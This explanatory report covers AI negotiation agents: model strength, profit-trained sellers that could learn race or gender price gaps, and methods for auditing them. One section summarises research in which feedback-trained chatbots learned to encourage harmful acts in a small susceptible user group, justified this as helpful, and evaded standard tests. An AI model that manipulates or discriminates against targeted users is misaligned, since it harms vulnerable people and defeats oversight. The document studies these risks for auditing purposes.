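Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent. They could test the instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. Everyone had the same goal, because the bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. A participant whose agents won $2,000 on average earned $2. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. A separate group of people bargained over the same car themselves.

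Outcomes depended heavily on who had written the agents' instructions. If the model alone had determined them, differences between participants should have been small and random. Most of the detailed figures come from eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated customers and so has an interest in the result. It reports that about 73% of the variation depended on who wrote the two agents' instructions, in an experiment with 299 participants who used agents and 304 who bargained for themselves. Imas and colleagues attribute about 17% of the variation to participants' measured characteristics. A numerical representation of the text of their instructions explained 63%.

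*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that people's gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about gender. The pattern was sometimes the reverse of the one among people bargaining for themselves. According to eLLMo, women who sold the car themselves did worse than men, but women's selling agents did better than men's. The summary doesn't give the size of either difference.

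The agents couldn't see whether a man or a woman had written their instructions, so the difference must have come from the instructions themselves. Perhaps women described a better strategy or set firmer limits, or perhaps the model responded to the tone of the writing. In either case, the agents did not bargain identically, so this difference is not a price gap in the strict sense. Removing names wouldn't eliminate it, just as removing names from résumés doesn't eliminate differences in wording.

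The reversal also means that women's results in ordinary bargaining may not predict their agents' results well. A woman who gets a worse price than a man when she sells a car herself might get a better one through an agent. But the study covered a single negotiation over a single model of car, and the paper's abstract mentions no result for race.

Fairness also seems to have influenced agents less than people. In eLLMo, people who bargained for themselves split the $4,000 equally in about 35% of deals, while agents did so in about 14%. The agents' results varied more, and some sellers got almost nothing. When people bargain with each other, the habit of splitting the difference protects those who bargain badly. Someone who writes poor instructions for an agent may lose much of that protection.

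### When one side has a better agent

The choice of model can also affect the price. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four versions of the same market for 69 employee volunteers. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model.

Employees exchanged goods based on the deals from only one version, in which everyone had Opus. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The disadvantage of having Haiku appeared in the mixed versions, whose deals nobody carried out.

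In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents made about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Opus got better prices as both seller and buyer. As a buyer, it paid $2.45 less for the same item, about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid for it, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

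Weaker agents did worst when they faced stronger ones. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages cover different items, so some of the difference may reflect what the agents were selling.

People had little sense of which model had got them better results. After the experiment, Anthropic asked participants to rank what they had bought and sold in each version, without telling them which model they had used. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

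Stronger models have had the same advantage in other experiments. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. On a $20,000 car, 2% is $400, almost the same as the price difference between Black women and white men in Chicago.

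Stronger agents have continued to exploit weaker ones as models have improved. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Illusion of Rationality*, which had leading models play three bargaining games. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games among more than 30 models. As models became more capable, the agents created more value together, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results, so a user with a weak model may not be able to compensate by giving it more time.

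Models differ in more than capability. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, but the share each side received depended partly on which company made its model and how patient the agent was told to be.

Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that better models made little difference. Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. Differences between the experiments may explain this. In Project Deal's mixed markets, people with different models traded with each other, so one could gain at the other's expense. If Imas and colleagues upgraded the buyer's and seller's models together, neither side would have gained an advantage.

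Participants in the car experiment also put much more thought into their instructions than those in Project Deal. They wrote a full strategy for a known product and could practise with it. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and a request to "negotiate hard" may have added little to what the model would have done anyway.

Anthropic assigned its models at random, so race and gender didn't affect who got the weaker one. Outside an experiment, people choose their own agents, and the best ones may cost more. Suppose half of one group and a quarter of another use an agent that makes them pay $400 more for a car. The first group would pay $100 more on average than the second, even if the seller didn't know which group each buyer belonged to. A paired audit in which every tester used the same agent would miss that difference.

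## Would training an agent for profit create or widen a gap?

Training an agent for profit would create a price gap if the agent could detect a customer's race or gender and this helped predict what they would pay. Training could also widen a gap the model already had, or shrink one that was losing sales. Experiments show that this kind of training can make agents far better at finding the customers who will pay the most. But no published experiment appears to have trained an agent for profit while showing it cues to race or gender, so the rest of the case depends on reasoning and related experiments.

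### The argument

Most of the agents described so far worked from instructions alone. Training one by reinforcement learning would tend to produce a price gap if four things were true:

1. The agent's reward rises with the price.
2. The agent can see a cue to the customer's group, or infer the group from something else.
3. Among the customers the agent trains on, the cue helps to predict what they will pay.
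4. The agent is able to discover that link and use it.

The policy with the highest reward would then use the cue, although nobody had asked for that. An agent that uses the cue can choose the best quote for each group, including the same quote for both, whereas one that ignores it must choose a single quote for everyone. Using the cue therefore can't reduce the best possible profit, and it increases that profit whenever the groups' best quotes differ, as they did for groups A and B in the earlier example.

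This argument is about the best possible policy, and real training may stop well short of it. Any of the four conditions can also fail.

### Does the reward rise with the price?

It does in the clearest example of such training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a language model to sell one product while negotiating with three buyers separately. The reward for a sale was

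reward = (price − cost) ÷ (list price − cost)

up to a maximum of 1. The seller got 0 if it made no deal and −1 if it broke a rule, for example by offering to sell below cost. One product, a storage bag for a pushchair, cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. Selling it for $19 earned a reward of 0.015, and selling it for $32.50 earned 0.847.

The maximum affects price gaps because the seller gains nothing by charging more than the list price. If it could get the list price from everyone, the gap would be zero. A seller of used cars or antiques often has no list price, so its agent might have no maximum.

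A badly designed reward can also fail to raise prices. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two models in two stages. They first had the models imitate negotiations by a stronger model, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most cases but usually made them reach fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the deal rate back up, but the models lost the gains in their share of the surplus. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, its deal rate went from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation and then to 99.0%. Its share of the surplus ended at 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it had before training.

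Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. A profitable deal could add to the score, but refusing a bad deal scored no higher than accepting it, so the models learned mainly to close deals. Such an agent gains little from cues about what a customer would pay.

### Can the agent see a cue?

An agent may find a proxy for race or gender even if the firm hides customers' names and addresses from it. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) describes a company that tests prices in different areas and then charges more where people keep buying. The higher prices can fall mostly on people with a certain skin colour, whether or not the company intended it.

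Reinforcement learning in effect runs such price tests on everything the agent can read, including spelling, vocabulary and the time of day if the chat shows it. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) quotes a similar warning that statistical models with hundreds of variables could sort customers into segments that closely follow race, gender or religion.

The sellers in published training experiments had no cues to buyers' race or gender. In the experiment where a seller bargained with three buyers, the seller saw the product, its own cost, the conversations, the offers and the number of messages left, and knew the buyers only by number. That experiment could show how well a seller learns to find a customer who will pay more, but not whether it would use race or gender to do so.

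### Does the cue predict what customers will pay?

Race probably helped predict how much American car buyers in the 1990s would pay, judging by the survey on sticker prices and the wider spread of prices that Black buyers paid. An agent trained on those customers could have earned more by using race. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of people who now bargain by text.

Loans could work in a similar way. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, notes that some groups may be less likely than others to turn down a loan when its price rises. A lender that charged more to anyone it expected to accept the higher price would then earn more from those groups, without considering race. The audit raises this as a theoretical possibility and doesn't show that the lender did it.

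Firms might train on simulated customers instead of real ones, because a simulator can supply thousands of negotiations cheaply and without losing any sales. The simulator's designer then determines whether a cue, such as a name, predicts anything. Liu and colleagues drew their buyers' budgets at random, so if they had also assigned names at random, the names would not have predicted budgets.

Other simulators do build in such links. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) simulates buyers negotiating over optional extras for a Mercedes saloon. The seller sees each buyer's age band, income band, household type, main use for the car and whether it is their first car, but not their race or gender. The starting point for a buyer's reservation price averages $6,800 for people earning under $60,000 and $17,200 for people earning $180,000 or more. Age affects income, so it also helps predict the reservation price.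 Lei's tables imply an average starting point of about $9,200 for buyers aged 18 to 25 and $13,400 for those over 50.

An agent trained in that simulator could learn to charge older people more even if it saw only their age. The gap would come from Lei's assumptions, not from real customers. If someone added race to the simulator and matched it to real incomes, the agent would probably learn to charge white buyers more on average, unlike the Chicago dealers.

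A link can also appear without anyone writing it into the simulator, because language models often play the buyers. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a model a short description of a consumer and had it shop for headphones with a seller's agent. One described a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable product. The researchers wrote each description to suggest one of six budgets between $50 and $500 without stating it. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay. On average, its estimates rose by $1.00 for every $1 increase in the suggested budget.

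The buyer models evidently acted out their descriptions consistently enough for another model to detect them. They might also act out stereotypes about race or gender. Even if a designer gave simulated Black and white buyers the same budgets, the model playing the Black buyers might concede sooner, as may have happened with the Latino buyers in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment.

Training for profit removes a false stereotype only if it is also false of the customers the agent trains on. If simulated customers fit the stereotype, the agent earns more by acting on it. It would then start out treating real customers the same way, and would correct the mistake only if it kept learning from real sales.

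### Can the agent find the link and use it?

Liu and colleagues have the best evidence that training teaches an agent to find and exploit customers who will pay more. Each round had three buyers, with budgets of 40% to 55%, 65% to 80% and 100% to 115% of the list price. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it couldn't bargain fully with all of them.

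In the paper's sample negotiation over the storage bag before training, the seller wrote only to the first buyer and sold for $19, capturing 1.5% of the difference between cost and list price. In the sample after training, it wrote to all three buyers and held out for the list price before selling to the richest for $32.50, capturing 84.7%. The buyers' hidden budgets differed between the two negotiations, so the averages over 256 negotiations are a better guide to the effect of training.

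| | Before training | After training | GPT-5.1 with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 35.5% | 82.8% | 68.0% |
| Share of the possible markup captured, when there was a deal | 4.8% | 70.0% | 18.1% |
| Deals made with the richest buyer | 57.1% | 99.5% | 38.2% |

The model was from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and Qwen models don't bargain hard as sellers by default. When Liang and Xu had Qwen agents bargain with each other, the buyers got 70% of the surplus on average.

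The seller first stopped offering to sell below cost, then closed more deals at prices close to cost. It began to get much higher prices and identify the richest buyer only after about 30 of the 72 training steps, and those two abilities developed together. If a price gap developed in the same way, a firm that checked its agent early in training could miss it.

Liu and colleagues removed shortcuts that could help the seller identify the richest buyer. They shuffled the buyers' positions and made every buyer open with a bid of 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever their budget. In a harder test with five buyers who could choose their own opening bids, the richest buyer made the highest opening bid 63.7% of the time. Untrained models did better at picking the richest buyer in this test, some apparently just by following the highest bid. A name that predicted a buyer's budget would be another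 shortcut, available to the seller before anyone made an offer.

The same group has also shown that an agent can learn useful behaviour that nobody specifically rewards. In *Learning to Sell*, a follow-up with several products for sale, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded the seller only for its total profit. The seller learned to match each buyer with a suitable product because that raised profit.

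Some models already adjust their prices to each opponent without being trained for profit. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models and describe the best bargaining as a form of price discrimination. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price until the buyer accepted. This way, o3 captured 77.0% of the surplus and still closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides. It took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, but only 67.7% against another copy of itself. A seller like this would charge more to any group whose members tended to concede early, even if it knew nothing about them. That would not be a price gap in the strict sense.

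Other untrained models also make poor use of the information they have. Lei's sellers had a profile of every buyer, and the three main models closed more than 99% of their deals, nearly always with their first offer. The best of them averaged $6,749, hardly more than the $6,572 earned by a program that chose its actions largely at random. A simple rule of opening high and then conceding earned $14,774 without using the profile. Lei did instruct the models to treat the profile as weak evidence, which may have reduced their use of it. Still, the result suggests that training might at first raise prices for everyone, since most of the missing profit could be earned that way.

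Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that knowing the buyer's priorities could even hurt a seller. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, the seller got a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. Its reasoning showed that it often understood these priorities, but it mostly used them to please the buyer. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 without the list to 0.402 with it, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

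Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, had 11 recent models set a separate price for each of 24 customers over about 79 rounds. Even the best model earned less than a third of the profit that a seller with perfect knowledge could have earned. The researchers left out details about the customers so that the models could not rely on stereotypes. Profit depended more on the margin per sale than on the number of sales, so a firm that chose the most profitable model would tend to get one that charged each customer more.

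These weaknesses are not much reassurance about trained agents. Cosentino and colleagues themselves suggest training models on the results of whole negotiations, as Liu and colleagues did successfully.

In the two-group example, an agent wouldn't need many sales to find the link. Quoting group B $2,000 earns an average of $420 more per customer than quoting $500. Individual results vary widely, but about 20 quotes at each price would be enough to distinguish that difference from chance. A difference a tenth as large would take about 2,000 quotes at each price. A language model would need more, because it has to separate the effect of the name from everything else that varies in a conversation.

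The result also depends on the starting model. One that already quotes women higher prices will try high quotes on women more often during training, so if those quotes raise profit, training will reinforce them sooner. If the price difference doesn't affect profit, the reward won't push the model to remove it. Bergemann and colleagues also penalised their models for moving too far from where they started, a common precaution that would help preserve existing behaviour.

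### Would behaviour make the cue useless?

The main objection is that a seller soon has better evidence than a name. A customer who asks about discounts, mentions a rival's price or hesitates over $40 reveals much more about what they will pay. Alavi and Nozari's experiment supports this. Even after they removed every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the conversations, the buyer's questions were informative enough that the estimates still rose by $0.93 for every $1 increase in the intended budget.

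Real shoppers are less consistent than a model acting out a description, and some will reveal little. Alavi and Nozari also tested buyers that had a budget in dollars and were told to keep it secret. The estimates then rose by only $0.21 for every $1 increase in the budget, because the seller's side could do little better than guess an average. A buyer's name would be more useful to a seller in that position, so an agent that guards its client's budget well might leave the seller relying more on the client's apparent group.

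How much evidence it takes to override a cue can be worked out for the two-group example. Before the conversation starts, 10% of group A and 28% of group B would pay $2,000 above the seller's cost. The rest of A would pay $500, and the rest of B would pay $100. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular customer would pay $2,000 after the seller learns something new:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

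Suppose a customer asks about a cheaper model, and 24% of people who would pay $2,000 do this, compared with 80% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of this evidence, is 0.24 ÷ 0.8, or 0.3. For a customer in group B, the odds of being willing to pay $2,000 fall from 28:72, or 0.389, to 0.117, which is a probability of 10.4%. The seller would now earn $209 on average by quoting $2,000, which is still more than the $100 it would earn by quoting $100, so it keeps the quote at $2,000.

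| What the seller learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an A customer would pay $2,000 | Chance that a B customer would | Best quote for A | Best quote for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% | 28% | $500 | $2,000 |
| Mild evidence against | 0.3 | 3.2% | 10.4% | $500 | $2,000 |
| Strong evidence against | 0.1 | 1.1% | 3.7% | $500 | $100 |
| Evidence in favour | 4 | 31% | 61% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

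Mild evidence leaves the $1,500 gap unchanged. Strong evidence reverses it, so that A pays $400 more. The seller now knows that neither customer is likely to pay $2,000, but it still uses each customer's group to guess what they would pay. The group stops being useful only when the conversation reveals everything the seller was using it to guess. A seller that knew every customer's exact limit would quote identical customers the same price, but it would leave no customer any surplus.

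The seller gets more evidence as a negotiation continues. Two independent pieces of mild evidence have a combined ratio of 0.09, which is enough to bring B's quote down to $100. The cue should therefore matter most in the opening offer, when the seller has no other evidence.

### Why an opening gap might last

The Chicago dealers don't fit this prediction well, because the gap for Black men did not shrink during the bargaining. Haggling may be weak evidence of what a customer would pay. A customer who would pay $2,000 will also bid low if they expect a discount, so the likelihood ratio for a low bid could be close to 1. The Chicago testers also stayed until the dealer ended the negotiation, whereas the gap in Lima disappeared once passengers had walked away from a taxi. Or the dealers may not have been weighing evidence at all.

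Language models have another tendency that could make an opening gap last. When Cosentino and colleagues examined 123 agreed sales of one type of car, the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed, and only weakly on how much the buyer and seller cared about price. If a trained agent kept this tendency, a customer who got a high opening quote because of their name would probably end up with a high final price, however well they argued.

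Training might shift the gap from the prices buyers are quoted to whether they get a deal. In the sample negotiation over the storage bag, the trained seller first quoted all three buyers the full list price of $34.99, then discriminated among them by choosing which one to spend its remaining messages on. If names had predicted budgets, it could have saved messages by ignoring buyers whose names suggested a small budget, and those buyers would have got no deal.

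### A model that learned whom to target

The closest experiment to the missing one studied manipulation instead of prices. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users treated the chatbot as a therapist and told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs or steal. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement to go ahead. A short background text implied that this group was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent.

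Even when the susceptible group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice, without being told to treat anyone differently. It also learned this when the background text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, so a less direct cue was enough. The main results come from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, but feedback training also made Google's Gemma 2 models behave harmfully, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

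This would match the pattern that the four conditions predict if the thumbs-up were a profit and the susceptible users were people who accept high quotes. But the chatbot had an easier task than a pricing agent would, because its two kinds of user rewarded opposite behaviour and the background text clearly distinguished them. Race is a much less reliable predictor of what someone will pay. In the two-group example, 72% of group B would refuse the $2,000 quote that earns the seller the most.

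Williams and colleagues also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A pricing agent might likewise give an innocent explanation for a discriminatory quote. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, probably because the test prompts did not resemble the users it had learned to target. A test for price gaps could fail in the same way if its prompts left out the cues an agent had learned to use.

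## How can a negotiation agent be tested for price gaps?

An auditor can send a negotiation agent pairs of buyers who write the same messages and differ only in a cue to race or gender, then compare the prices they get. This is the Chicago method, except that a program replaces the human testers. Ayres and Siegelman needed several months for their 306 test visits. A program can run thousands of negotiations in much less time and start each one afresh, so that the agent doesn't remember earlier buyers.

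The speed lets auditors measure small price gaps. Whether the result applies to real customers depends on which cues the auditor uses, how the test buyers bargain and how closely the tested agent matches the one customers deal with.

### Setting up the pairs

Suppose a firm wants to test an agent that sells used cars. The auditor first keeps the car, its cost and list price, and the agent's instructions the same for both buyers in a pair, so that the agent's information differs only in who the buyer is. Other pairs ask about other cars, since a result for a small Honda might not hold for a van.

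The buyer should follow a script. If a language model plays the buyer, the auditor can't tell which side caused a gap, as in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* by using a counterpart that runs on fixed rules. The rules set every price, and the wording of a message can't change it. All 13 agents they tested faced the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results came from the agents.

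In an audit, the simplest rule is for the buyer to make a fixed list of bids, such as $20,000, then $20,800, then $21,400, whatever the agent replies. If the buyer split the difference instead, a higher opening offer from the agent would raise the buyer's bids, which could carry a gap in opening offers into the final price. The script also needs stock answers to likely questions, such as whether the buyer has looked elsewhere.

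In some pairs, both buyers should have the same cue. Two buyers with the same name will often get different prices because a language model's replies vary by chance, and these pairs measure the size of that variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that an auditor can easily misuse this measure of noise. In an early draft, they compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even with no disparity. If two identical buyers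 get prices $100 apart on average, the highest and lowest prices for six identical buyers will average about $225 apart. A fair test compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six runs that all have the same cue.

The auditor should also check that the test can detect a real gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this by planting gaps of known size in models' rankings of medical cases. Their analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. For a car-selling agent, the auditor could add a secret instruction to charge buyers with certain names $200 more and see whether the audit detects the gap.

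Finally, every name should appear with every car equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally broke this rule in one part of their study, where Black names appeared on weaker job applications than white names. Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### Choosing the cues

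An auditor could signal a buyer's race or gender through:

- a name in the chat account or email signature
- a dialect, such as African American English, in all of the buyer's messages
- a delivery address
- a stated identity, such as a remark that the buyer is a Black woman
- a customer profile that the agent can look up

A name is the easiest detail to change. The auditor needs many names for each group so that one unusual name can't determine the result. Salinas and colleagues left out "Denzel Washington", for example, because a model might associate the name with the actor.

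Names can't stand in for the other cues, though. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, law and salaries. They signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or a stated identity. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite racial gaps. Salary advice from all three models showed such reversals for both race and gender. About a third of the time, a single cue gave a different direction for the racial gap than most cues did.

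Models often don't infer what an auditor's cue is meant to signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified 99.3% of Black users from a stated identity, but only 9.7% from dialect and between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, depending on the list of names. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions also followed its own guesses more closely than the cues. The race it inferred was associated with a $1,239 difference in suggested salary, while the race the cue was meant to signal was associated with a difference of only $238, which could be chance.

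An auditor should ask the model, in a separate session, what it infers from each cue. A cue can still be harmful even if the model doesn't guess the buyer's race from it. The model OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

Dialect also changes a message's grammar and readability, and the models' answers varied with the readability of the prompt. An auditor could add buyers who write equally informal standard English to see whether the agent responds to the dialect or just to informality.

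A profile can contain cues to ethnicity and gender even without a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes tests of 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore, in which languages helped the models infer ethnicity and hobbies helped with gender. A seller's database might hold similar cues, such as past purchases.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately. If the agent charges Black buyers $300 more when they state their race and $300 less when they write in dialect, the price gaps average to zero, even though each one is a problem.

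### What to record

A single price can miss much of what happens in a negotiation. The auditor should record at least the following:

| Measure | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Opening offer | At this point the two buyers differ only in the cue |
| Final offer or agreed price | It is the closest measure of what the customer would pay |
| Average concession | The agent may give ground more slowly to one group |
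| Number of rounds | Extra haggling costs the buyer time |
| Refusals and failed deals | A comparison of completed sales leaves these out |
| Deposits, fees and add-ons | Two buyers may get the same price but different extra charges |

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calculates an agent's average concession as the difference between its opening and final offers, divided by the number of offers after the opening one. An agent that opens at $23,000 and reaches $21,400 after four more offers has conceded an average of $400 per offer.

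Discrimination can also move from one stage of a transaction to another. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, cites research on ride-hailing platforms that changed what drivers could see when a passenger requested a ride. After the change, researchers no longer found discrimination in drivers' decisions to accept requests, but they did find it in decisions to cancel accepted rides. A negotiation agent that first learns the buyer's name at checkout could similarly discriminate at that stage by adding a fee or withdrawing the offer.

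An audit also needs a rule for missing answers. Salinas and colleagues got a usable number from GPT-4 in 99.96% of their prompts. They replaced the missing answers with the median for the same race and gender, because dropping them could have biased the result. A negotiation agent may fail to reach a deal much more often, and filling in a typical price would hide those failures. The auditor can instead use the agent's last offer as the price, as the Chicago researchers did, and report the share of failed deals separately.

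### Calculating the gap

The fixed-effects equation that Ayres and Siegelman used for dealers' profits works equally well for an AI seller's prices. With a term for the order of the two negotiations, it is

P<sub>ai</sub> = μ<sub>a</sub> + βC<sub>ai</sub> + γF<sub>ai</sub> + ε<sub>ai</sub>

- P<sub>ai</sub> is the price that buyer i (1 or 2) gets in pair a.
- μ<sub>a</sub> is the effect of everything the two buyers share, such as the car and the agent's instructions. This is the "fixed effect" of the pair.
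- C<sub>ai</sub> is 1 if the buyer has the cue being studied, such as a Black woman's name, and 0 if the buyer has the comparison cue, such as a white man's name.
- β is the price gap, the number the audit is trying to estimate.
- F<sub>ai</sub> is 1 if this negotiation came first in the pair and 0 otherwise, and γ is the effect of going first.
- ε<sub>ai</sub> is chance.

As in the Chicago study, comparing prices within each pair removes μ<sub>a</sub>. If the order is random or has no effect, the estimate of β is the average price difference within pairs. For example, three pairs with differences of $300, −$150 and $450 give an estimate of $200. To test several groups at once, the auditor adds a separate C and β for each group.

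A few extreme negotiations could produce a large average gap, so it also helps to count how often each group got the better offer. In Chicago, white men got the lower final offer in two-thirds of the pairs. Their advantage in those pairs averaged nearly $900, compared with $167 for testers from the other groups when they did better.

### How many pairs?

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on how much the differences vary from pair to pair. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The required number is then

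pairs = (2.8 × standard deviation of the paired differences ÷ gap)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The pairs with identical cues provide a first estimate of the standard deviation. If it is $600, detecting a $50 gap takes (2.8 × 600 ÷ 50)², or about 1,129 pairs.

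| Gap to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| $25 | 4,516 |
| $50 | 1,129 |
| $100 | 282 |
| $200 | 71 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, but software makes even the largest of these audits practical. For example, Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs of job applications to test each of their 14 models.

By the same reasoning, the Chicago study was too small to reveal much about white women. Dealers' final offers were $129 higher for them than for their white male partners, with a standard error of about $123. A study with that standard error has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.8 × $123, or $344, and would probably miss a much smaller one. An 80% chance of detecting a $129 gap would have required about 380 pairs, but the study had only 53.

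The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Two names that each appear in 500 negotiations provide much less evidence about a group than 1,000 different names would. Treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error look too small, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the audit needs four times as many pairs.

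Adding new cars and names helps a test detect smaller price gaps more than repeating the same negotiation does. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. Asking ten times as many questions instead would reduce it to about 4.2%.

### Showing that a gap is small

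A firm that wants to show its agent has no important price gap needs more than a failure to find one, since a small audit will miss most gaps. The 95% confidence interval for the price gap for white women in Chicago runs from about −$112 to $370, so the data are consistent with no gap and with one almost as large as the gap for Black women.

To show that a price gap is small, the auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. If the margin is $50, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −$50 and $50. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests, one against each limit, each with a 5% risk of error.

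*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the number of pairs an audit needs grows without limit as the true gap approaches the margin. With the same $600 standard deviation and a $50 margin, an audit needs about 1,230 pairs for an 80% chance of success if the true gap is zero, 2,470 if it is $20 and 22,300 if it is $40.

Vohra and Ravikiran used this kind of test to check whether models penalised Black applicants when ranking them side by side. They set the margin at 0.067 rank positions, the largest penalty for any minority group in an earlier study. They could rule out a penalty that large in hiring, but their tests in lending and medical triage weren't precise enough to do so, so the lack of a significant gap there is much weaker evidence against a penalty.

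The auditor must choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains, the data only show which effects are too large to be plausible, not that the remaining ones are unimportant. That limit can still be useful, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends reporting the tightest one the data support, which is the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. An audit with 1,129 pairs and an estimated gap of $8 could rule out a gap above $37. For white women in Chicago, the limit is about $331.

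A very large audit can detect price gaps too small for most buyers to care about. With 100,000 pairs, a $5 gap on a $20,000 car would be statistically significant. The audit's report should give the gap in dollars as well as its significance.

An audit that tests five cues on three groups and six measures makes 90 comparisons. At the 5% level, four or five would look significant by chance. Standard corrections require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and they must include comparisons that the auditor doesn't report. The auditor should also name the main comparison before the test. Born and colleagues first explored salary advice with open-ended questions, then registered a plan before running their larger study.

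### Putting a price on a cue

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) introduced another way to measure a cue's effect in money. The researchers asked models to recommend one of two nearly identical products, such as headphones. One product's description had an extra sentence, for example that it was a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers. The researchers raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the cue's "price-equivalent". For GPT-4o, the best-seller claim was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product.

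The method distinguishes between cues that otherwise look equally strong. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, but the cues' price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

Buecheler and colleagues didn't test race or gender, but an auditor could adapt their method to do so. Two buyers could bid for the same car, and the agent would choose which one to sell to. If the agent preferred a white buyer until a Black buyer bid $300 more, the racial cue would be worth $300. The auditor would have to raise each buyer's bid in turn, because the original method can't measure a cue that makes the agent less likely to choose a product.

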